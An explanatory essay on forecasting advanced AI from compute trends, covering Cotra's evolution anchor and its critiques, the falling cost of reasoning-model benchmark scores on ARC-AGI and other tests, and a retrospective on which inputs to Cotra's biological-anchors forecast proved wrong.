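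Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, arrived at a similar total. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and the "anchors" are biology-based estimates of the computation needed to train it. For her evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^21 animals alive at any time and by 10,000 FLOP/s per animal, her figure for a nematode (a tiny worm), to get 10^41 FLOP. By her figures, the world's nematodes together do slightly more computing than all human brains.

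The two totals agree partly because both use a low figure for the computation needed to simulate a neuron. Cotra's works out to about 33 FLOP/s for each of a nematode's roughly 300 neurons. More detailed models of neurons would give far larger totals.

At today's 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a sponsor with $100 billion can buy 10^29 FLOP. Cotra's total is 12 orders of magnitude larger. If computing keeps getting ten times cheaper every 5.8 years, the sponsor could afford the run in about 70 years, shortly before 2100. The table gives the wait for the other estimates with the same budget.

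| Neuron model | Speed for a one-year run | Wait at a tenfold time of 5.8 years | Wait at 8.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published low end | 10^31 FLOP/s | 55 years | 78 years |
| Groups of neurons, 1 FLOP/s per neuron | 10^34 FLOP/s | 72 years | 102 years |
| Simple neuron | 10^37 FLOP/s | 90 years | 127 years |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 10^40 FLOP/s | 108 years | 152 years |
| Many compartments | 10^44 FLOP/s | 131 years | 185 years |

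Spending $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world economy produces in a year, would bring each date forward by only 17 to 25 years.

The bigger problem is that prices would have to fall by at least 12 orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed they would level off after six. On conventional chips, the cost of electricity may stop the decline after only about 3.6. Even if chips became 200 times as energy-efficient as an H100, the electricity for 10^41 FLOP would cost $25 quintillion, and the run would use as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the sun in almost 90 years. A straightforward rerun therefore never becomes affordable on conventional chips, and the dates in the table only show where the price trend would lead if it continued.

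### How much of evolution's work was wasted?

A rerun could still be practical if engineers can skip most of the work evolution did. Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps an animal reproduce, and often it doesn't. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. Much of the selection in our past acted on other traits, such as immune defences against constantly evolving parasites. Mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring, and a species can get stuck with a design that no small change improves.

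Engineers could avoid much of this by scoring candidates directly on intelligence, with tests that get gradually harder, and by not producing variations that never work. Shulman and Bostrom thought this would save many orders of magnitude in computation, but could not say whether that meant 5, 10 or 25.

If rerunning evolution would take 3 × 10^41 FLOP in total, efficiency savings of 5 orders of magnitude would leave a wait of 43 to 61 years, but prices would still have to fall further than conventional chips seem to allow. Savings of 10 orders of magnitude would shorten the wait to 14 to 20 years and keep the required price drop within those limits. Savings of 25 would cut the cost to about 3 cents, for less computation than it took to train AlexNet, which is not believable. Savings that large make sense only if the total is based on the most detailed neuron models, in which case the cost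 would be about $400 million. The answer therefore depends much more on guesses about efficiency than on the price trend, and those guesses lead to answers ranging from "never" to "already affordable".

Modern AI suggests that large savings in computation are possible. Backpropagation calculates which changes should improve a neural network, while a genetic algorithm makes random changes and tests which ones help. Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 review of the criticisms, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In Cotra's model, the animals of the past together performed that much computation in two seconds. The review also reports that Marius Hobbhahn considered evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would cut the weight Cotra gave this anchor from 10% to 3%.

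But GPT-4 learned from text written by people, whose intelligence had already evolved. It is good evidence that engineers don't need 10^41 FLOP to build capable AI, but much weaker evidence about how much computation a search starting from nothing would need.

### A world for the animals to live in

The estimates so far leave out the surroundings that neurons respond to. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) makes this objection using the example of AlphaGo, whose training required simulating the Go board as well as the player. Rerunning evolution would similarly require simulating a planet. Sempere estimated that the video game Minecraft needs about 500 billion FLOP/s, while a planet with a realistic atmosphere could be too much for today's supercomputers.

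Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running one Minecraft world for a billion years would add only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10^41. But that single world would have to hold all 10^21 animals. If the sponsor instead used as much computation for the world as for the brains, every five-by-five-metre plot on Earth would get enough for its own copy of Minecraft. That might be enough for large animals, but each plot would also hold about 50 million nematodes. Giving every worm its own copy would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, which would delay the date by another 45 to 63 years.

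Simulating every atom would take far more computation. One blogger's estimate, which Ahuja and Schmidt correct for an apparent typing error, is 10^60 FLOP, assuming one operation per atom per second. That is far too low, because molecular simulations advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second.

Shulman and Bostrom doubted that anyone would need such detail. They thought the best environment for evolving intelligence would probably look quite unlike nature, because engineers could design it to reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes. MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems* describes a small example in which simulated agents evolved eyes. Agents that had to tell objects apart were more likely to evolve camera-type eyes like ours. Eyes are a much easier target, though, because researchers know what they are for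 and how they work. Nobody knows which simulated world would favour general intelligence. Putting the evolving brains in robots would remove the need to simulate a world, but the real world can't be sped up, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest adequate world, then gave up because they realised they had gone from estimating what evolution needed to guessing what might be enough. Every shortcut has this problem. The evolutionary estimate is persuasive because evolution did produce intelligence, and a version that requires less computation hasn't been shown to work.

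Researchers also lack a suitable artificial genome. A genetic algorithm can only find designs that its code can describe. Jennifer Lin, another critic whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, argues that nobody knows how to specify the space of brain designs that evolution searched. Real brains, for instance, have complicated feedback loops, and their structure changes over a lifetime. The researcher Eric Baum has suggested that the way genomes are organised was a valuable result of earlier evolution. If so, some of the important evolution happened before there were any neurons to count, and engineers would have to repeat it or invent a replacement.

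### Starting from sunlight instead

An estimate based on energy avoids counting animals. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil started with the energy the Earth radiates, which by Landauer's principle is enough for at most about 10^47 bit erasures a year. Living things use only a small fraction of that energy, and use it far less efficiently than physics allows. After adjusting for this, he put evolution's total computation at around 10^45 FLOP, a figure he considered high enough to be safe.

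Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human brain and got an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, and the Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^33 joules in a billion years. Multiplying the two gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, far above their bound, so the bound must include large further discounts. Discounts are reasonable because most of that sunlight never reached a nervous system, but they make the result an estimate rather than a firm limit.

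Neither figure sets an upper limit on the cost of a simulation, because a computer can need far more energy to simulate a process than the process itself uses.

### How lucky was the Earth?

All the dates above assume that one rerun would be enough. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets like ours, an engineer would need about a million reruns on average, which would add six orders of magnitude to the computation needed and 35 to 49 years to the wait. The inhabitants of a planet where intelligence evolved would have no direct sign that they were lucky, because they could not have found themselves on any other kind of planet (an observation selection effect).

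In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares the evolution of intelligence with that of sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so finding it is evidence that it evolves fairly easily. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because even if it arose on only one planet in 10^1000, everyone able to ask how hard it is to evolve would live on such a planet.

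How serious this problem is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, the fact that you exist favours theories on which many observers exist. There are vastly more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so the assumption almost rules out the possibility that intelligence evolved here through extreme luck. This solves the problem, but the assumption has serious drawbacks. It can outweigh almost any evidence from biology, and anyone who accepts it and sees even a small chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must be certain that they do.

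Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. Our own evolution then provides very little evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, but other facts about life on Earth are still informative.

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us, as did crows. The selection effect guarantees intelligence only among our own ancestors, so these animals suggest that getting from a worm's brain to a crow's is not extremely hard. However, they all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and those neurons may have evolved by luck. No other lineage shows that getting from a crow's abilities to ours is easy.

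The timing of intelligence on Earth is also evidence of how many hard steps its evolution took. A hard step is one that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. Intelligence appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period. Among planets where intelligence appears after n hard steps, the share where it appears at least that early is 0.8^n, which is 21% for 7 steps, about 1% for 20, and about two in ten billion for 100. The Earth's history therefore probably contains only a few hard steps, and it is very unlikely that more than one of them came in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

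This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks and we hear only from those who succeed. In those successful attempts, even a lock that would normally take a million years to pick opens after about a quarter of an hour. One step in our past could therefore have been extremely unlikely without changing the timing we see.

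How much a hard step matters depends on where in evolution it came. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it, because they already have computers. If it was the first nervous system, they can study living animals and copy what they find. A hard step between apes and humans would be the worst case, but the timing makes it the least likely.

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil put the adjustment for luck at no more than six orders of magnitude. His figure relies on a model by Hanson in which only about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that expands through space. The adjustment is far smaller than 10^20 because one long search, in which each improvement builds on the last, achieves much more than many separate short ones. The limit is only as reliable as this model of alien civilisations, for which there is hardly any direct evidence.

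### Is 10^41 really an upper bound?

Forecasters have mainly used the evolution anchor as a cautious upper limit on the computation that AI could need, but it isn't a firm limit on what a literal rerun would need. A detailed environment could add eight orders of magnitude or more, low odds of intelligence evolving could add six, and the estimate leaves out the computation needed to invent a genome. Cotra assigned a further 10% probability to all her anchors being much too low.

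The figure is more convincing as an upper limit on the computation AI needs by any method. It would be too low only if engineers, with gradients, human data and working brains to study, needed more computation than blind selection did. Sempere still believed that this much computation would very probably be enough to produce human-level intelligence. He suggested that his objection should change most people's forecasts by between 0.1% and 10%.

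Shulman and Bostrom doubted that savings would ever be large enough for the argument from genetic algorithms to succeed. They turned to a looser argument: if blind selection could produce intelligence without great difficulty, clever engineers should be able to as well. This argument does not require 10^41 operations, but it depends on how good engineers are at finding new ideas.

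## How quickly do expensive ways of running AI models become cheap?

An evolutionary search for intelligence would happen once, before anyone had a working AI. A finished language model can also search, each time it is given a hard problem, by reasoning at length or trying many answers. This uses run-time compute, the operations a model performs on each task, rather than the training compute that produced it. There is a good record of how quickly expensive results become cheap, because providers publish their prices and testers publish their costs. Since 2024, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, far faster than the price of an operation.

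### Three ways to spend more on a problem

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. A simple model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations (FLOP) per token, or two for each parameter. The easiest way to use more computation is therefore to let the model write more before it answers. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps and backtrack when they find a mistake, and many have a setting for how long to continue.

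In repeated sampling, the user gives a model the same problem many times, with some randomness so that the answers differ, and keeps the best one. The attempts don't depend on each other, so they can all run at once.

Program search looks for an explicit rule that solves a problem. It suits puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, a series of tests from the ARC Prize foundation. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns one grid in each pair into the other, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. A computer can generate many short programs, run each on the example pairs and keep those that work on every pair. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 5% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024, though basic enumeration of programs had solved up to half of them years earlier. Newer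 systems use a model to propose the programs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes "refinement loops" that keep revising a candidate program for each puzzle.

### When do extra attempts help?

If a model gets a problem right in a share p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. But the user still has to find the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones.

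In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt problems up to 10,000 times. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from open-source software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. At 0.72 cents an attempt, 250 attempts cost $1.80 per problem.

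Each further gain took many more attempts. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, c, often follows this curve:

**c ≈ exp(a × k^b)**

Here a and b are negative constants, about −1.84 and −0.21 if the curve passes through the two SWE-bench results. If the curve holds beyond those results, 10,000 attempts would solve about 76% of the problems. Solving 90% would take nearly 900,000 attempts, at about $6,300 per problem.

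Extra attempts soon stopped helping on maths word problems, which, unlike software, don't come with tests that automatically reject most wrong answers. On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and to 98.4% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a reward model (a model that scores answers) chose the answer, the biggest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting fails on hard problems because the right answer may appear in only 1% of attempts, less often than some wrong answer.

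A checker has to be very accurate, because right answers to hard problems are rare. If a model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones, about ten wrong answers pass for every right one. More attempts don't improve the ratio. Proof checkers such as Lean, which verify every step of a formal proof, almost never pass a wrong proof. Software tests are less reliable. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. In a set of 122 programming-contest problems, 35 had tests that rejected correct solutions.

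A cheap model can beat an expensive one if it gets several attempts at each problem and there is a way to check which attempts succeed. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The comparison favours the cheap model, because the benchmark's own tests were used to pick out the successful attempts, and a programmer with a new bug wouldn't have those tests.

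Extra attempts also can't make up for an ability the model lacks. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none, regardless of the number of attempts, perhaps because their training data included less code.

Cheaper computing helps repeated sampling most when there is a reliable way to check the answers. Without one, results can stop improving after about 100 attempts, a number that is already affordable.

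### From $4,560 a puzzle to 2 cents

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that it had kept off the public web. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 75.7% at a cost of $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle. People had solved such puzzles for about $5 each.

The o3 costs are estimates, because OpenAI had not yet set a price. ARC Prize now values the tokens at $80 per million, the price of a later model, o3-pro. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens, which cost $4.45 at that price.

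In ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a Chinese model dated July 31, 2026 solved 89% of the puzzles in the same category at 2 cents each. The yearly fall depends on which version of o3 is the starting point:

| Starting point, December 2024 | Score | Cost per puzzle | Fall to 2 cents | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 | 1,300-fold | 85-fold |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 | 228,000-fold | 2,000-fold |

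ARC Prize rounds costs to the nearest cent, so the yearly rates could be anywhere from 75 to 100 and from 1,800 to 2,500.

The rate is as high as 2,000-fold a year mainly because o3's extra attempts were poor value. They multiplied the computation by 172 and raised the score by 12 points. If V4 Flash makes one attempt at each puzzle, where o3 made 1,024, that difference accounts for about a thousandfold of the total fall in cost. The rest is a 220-fold fall in the cost of each attempt, or about 29-fold a year. Better chips contributed very little, since at the growth rates for GPUs, a dollar bought only 1.6 to 1.9 times as much computation after those 19 months.

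Newer models still benefit from longer reasoning, especially on harder puzzles. Moving V4 Flash from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest raised its score from 84% to 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 46% to 61% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. But according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as models reason for longer.

Models with equal scores may also differ in ability, because developers can train models for a well-known test. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and later developers had more time to prepare. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a possible case of such training on the newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record but only tied with two other models on a private set of similar games.

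A specialised model can score highly on ARC for very little money. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC data. Training it and solving about 76% of the public puzzles took a little over four hours on one H100. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, that is about $12, or 3 cents a puzzle. This result isn't directly comparable with o3's 75.7%, because the public puzzles seem to be easier (o3 also did better on them). Still, some of the fall in ARC costs probably reflects a better fit to the test, and the cost of general reasoning may have fallen less.

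### The cost of a benchmark score

The result of comparing two systems depends heavily on which two are chosen. In 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 21% of ARC-AGI-1 at about 5 cents a puzzle, while the company's older o1-pro cost about $11 a puzzle for a similar score. Much of that 220-fold difference may only reflect that o1-pro was poor value.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, reduced this problem by fitting a trend to many models. They collected the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on several benchmarks, so multiplying tokens by prices gave the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted this equation:

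**log(cost) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × time + error**

The logit of a score is the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. β2 is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost at a fixed score. The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a well-informed buyer would not choose it.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Open models only |
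|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | Too few models |

The software estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that costs did not fall at all.

An earlier study by Epoch AI found much faster declines. It measured the price per token of models that matched an older model's score on one of six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the declines across all the scores ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

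Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's. The most important is that they count every token. Reasoning models write far more tokens than older models, so if the price per token falls tenfold but a model uses five times as many tokens, the total cost only halves. Their data also start a year later than Epoch AI's, which run from April 2023 to March 2025, so they miss some of the rapid early price cuts. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

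The 900-fold rate is especially weak evidence. Based on Epoch AI's data, it probably comes from only four models that matched GPT-4o on the science questions, all released over seven months in 2024. The lowest price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, or about 60-fold, and the yearly rate extrapolates that decline to a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

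### Hardware, competition and better methods

Prices can also fall because sellers accept smaller profits. To limit this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models, which any company can download and host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. They divided this by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware and attributed the remaining factor of about 3.2 to algorithmic progress.

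The divisor is slightly wrong because it again treats a 30% gain in performance per dollar as a 30% price cut. The correct divisor, 1.3, would leave a factor of about 3.5, and Epoch AI's newer hardware growth rate of 49% a year would leave about 3.1. The error makes little difference because hardware is a small part of the total.

The estimate depends much more on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models instead of only the best-value ones, the cost of a given GPQA score fell just 1.2-fold a year, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4. They suspect that developers designed many of the other models for different goals, such as speed. That is plausible, but the best-value estimate then describes what a careful buyer could get, and an average buyer may have gained much less.

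Most of the progress doesn't show up in token prices. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of a token halves every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which is only slightly faster than the price of computation falls. The models in each price range also keep improving, so buyers get better answers as well as cheaper tokens. The table compares the different measures.

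| What the buyer pays for | Yearly fall in price | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| An operation on a GPU | 1.3- to 1.5-fold | 5.8–8.2 years |
| A token from an economy or mid-range model | 1.6- to 1.9-fold | 3.7–5.1 years |
| A benchmark score, counting all tokens | 5- to 12-fold | 11–18 months |
| A benchmark score, by price per token | 9- to 900-fold | 4–13 months |
| An ARC-AGI-1 score at least as high as o3's | 85- to 2,000-fold | 4–6 months |

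### Why dates based on hardware come too late

In July 2026, the cost of matching o3's best score fell to 2 cents a puzzle. A forecast made in December 2024, assuming only that hardware would improve tenfold every 5.8 to 8.2 years, would have put that date between 2056 and 2068. It would have put the date for matching the $5 a puzzle that people charged at 2042 at the earliest.

The hardware trend measures the price of an operation, but the number of operations needed for a given result also fell, and much faster. If the cost of the result falls 5- to 10-fold a year, a thousandfold gap closes in three to just over four years, compared with 17 to 25 years through hardware alone.

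This faster rate applies only after somebody has achieved the result at some price. Before o3, nobody could have measured the cost of getting a language model to solve 87.5% of ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to that score. The later savings also depended on new ideas, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, and designs that use only part of the network for each token.

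Costs also seem to fall more slowly as a result gets older. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold, not much faster than hardware costs. A thousandfold fall in four years is therefore believable for a recent achievement, but assuming the same pace for another decade would be much riskier.

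### Why the best results stay expensive

While the cost of reaching any particular score fell, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Users spend the savings on harder problems. If inference (running a trained model) becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as before. On GPQA, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. On the mathematics and software tests, higher spending made much less difference.

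ARC Prize's tests show the same pattern. Running V4 Flash on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles now costs about $2. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September. The run cost $26,098, according to R&D World. A second run, using OpenAI's own software for managing the model's context (the text it can refer to as it works), cost $18,817.

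Better software had already helped an earlier model on the same test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high and worked more efficiently once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize found that brute-force approaches to these games still need far more moves than people do, but the best models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

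Results on the previous version of the test already cost much less. The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2025 contest solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents each, under strict limits on computation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next year's winner solved 91.25% and that anyone can run the program offline. V4 Flash solved 61.4% of a different set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 4 cents each.

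Higher chip rents can delay these savings, but usually not for long. If the cost of a given result falls fivefold a year for other reasons, the 38% rise in H100 contract prices delays the savings by two to three months, and the 160% rise in H200 rents delays them by about seven. Higher rents are an added expense for anyone who always wants the best result available and needs more computation every year to get it.

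## How much do falling computing prices shift forecasts of advanced AI?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is the best-known attempt to predict when advanced AI will arrive by combining hardware prices with spending and algorithms. It estimated that transformative AI would arrive in about 2052. Few forecasters who expect current methods to succeed now think it will take that long. Enough years have passed to check which of Cotra's inputs were wrong, and the price of computing was one of the more accurate ones.

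### How Cotra's model works

The model estimates when a developer could first afford to train a transformative AI. It uses the waiting-time formula with all three rates, but with a probability distribution for the number of operations needed instead of a single figure.

To estimate that number, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing it. There is no agreed meaning of "training" a brain, so she used six different answers. Epoch AI lists the medians and the weights she gave them:

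| Comparison | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

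The last 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The three neural-network rows describe a network that computes about as fast as a brain and has the usual number of parameters for its speed. The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. It might be a second for a network that predicts the next word, and years for one that learns to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the model.

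For the number of operations a developer could afford, she used these inputs:

- **Price:** A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. The price of computing then halves every 2.5 years, until a dollar buys 10^24.
- **Spending:** The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- **Algorithms:** The operations needed halve every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between the six comparisons.

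The medium-horizon network has the most weight. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 75 million times too few to train it. By 2047, computing is 450 times cheaper, and spending has risen 300-fold to its cap of about $300 billion (1% of US GDP today). Algorithms that double in efficiency every three years are 500 times better than in 2020. Multiplying the three gives 68 million, so the training run becomes affordable that year or soon after. If algorithms double in efficiency every two years, the date is 2042.

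The overall median is later because of limits on algorithmic progress and because more than half the probability lies above the medium-horizon median. In Cotra's model, transformative AI had an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

In this example, cheaper hardware accounts for about a third of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude. If computing had stopped getting cheaper in 2025, the forecast date would have moved from 2047 to 2074.

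### Which inputs were wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Many of his numbers came from John Crox, who had checked a related model against Epoch AI's data the year before. Tom Davidson published that model in 2023. It builds on Cotra's but includes the effect of AI speeding up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model's main prediction is that about three years will pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

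Alexander found that Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close to the actual figures. Cotra's trend gives 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2026. An H100 delivered the same amount at October's rental price, and the rounded figure of 10^18 is about twice as high.

Their large mistake was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve only about 1.3× a year, while Epoch AI estimates 3×. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't test their improvements directly on a system that nobody has built.

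A halving every 16 months is growth of about 1.7× a year, so Cotra would still have been well short of 3× even if she had used the study's rate unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error and the choice of study for the rest. Alexander thinks the study's rate was lower because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the best savings, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room for improvement.

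Alexander's summary compares an actual 10.7-fold yearly improvement in AI with the 3.6-fold improvement it mistakenly says Cotra and Davidson expected. The 3.6 is Epoch AI's own figure for yearly growth in physical computation, before any gains from algorithms. Cotra's inputs multiply to about 2.4× a year, and Davidson's original settings give about 2.5×.

OpenAI's GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly 12 orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's range. If effective compute grew 3.6× a year, it would close that gap by 2042, a decade before Cotra's median. If it grew 2.4× a year, it would do so by 2051. The forecasters were therefore further off than Alexander's comparison suggests.

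Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch AI's numbers. The new growth rates alone moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do a few per cent of AI research, which greatly reduced the computation needed for full automation.

### Hardware's share of the growth

Growth rates multiply, so their logarithms show how much each one contributes. These are Epoch AI's factors as Alexander gives them:

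| What grows | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips and data centres | 1.7× | 0.23 | 22% |
| Computation per dollar | 1.4× | 0.15 | 14% |
| Length of training runs | 1.5× | 0.18 | 17% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.0× | 0.48 | 46% |
| All four | 10.7× | 1.03 | 100% |

Cheaper hardware supplies about one seventh of the total growth in effective computation, measured in orders of magnitude. Newer figures give a similar share. If the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5× a year, computation per dollar 1.49× and algorithmic efficiency 3×, the share is still about one seventh. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6× a year, the share is nearer one ninth.

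The next table shows how long it takes to cover 12 orders of magnitude when only some of the rates change. It ignores all limits on growth.

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2.4× | 31 years |
| Cotra's rates, but computation per dollar grows 1.49× a year | 2.7× | 27 years |
| Cotra's rates, but computing stops getting cheaper | 1.8× | 45 years |
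| Cotra's rates, but algorithms improve 3× a year | 5.6× | 16 years |
| Epoch AI's rates | 10.7× | 12 years |
| Epoch AI's rates, but computing stops getting cheaper | 7.7× | 14 years |

Replacing Cotra's rate of hardware progress with the fastest recent estimate moves the forecast date for advanced AI four years earlier, while correcting the rate of algorithmic progress moves it 15 years earlier. A halt in hardware progress delays the date by 14 years at Cotra's rates but by only two at Epoch AI's.

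One seventh probably understates the importance of hardware, because the four factors aren't independent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In an invented example, a new network design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. The better algorithm isn't worth much until someone pays for the larger run, but the table lists the whole gain under algorithms. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas.

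### Three critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method because he didn't believe that counting a brain's operations shows how much computing a machine needs. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such approach has replaced large neural networks, and that measured progress has mostly been smooth. But he sees merit in Yudkowsky's related argument that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would look for better ones and probably find them, so AI would arrive earlier anyway.

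Alexander points out that the extreme biological comparisons roughly cancel, so keeping only a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the model's date. That answers the complaint about odd inputs, such as the worms in the evolution estimate, but the central comparison could still be wrong. The effect of such an error depends on the speed of growth. If the true requirement is a thousand times larger, the date is about eight years later at Cotra's rates and three years later at Epoch AI's.

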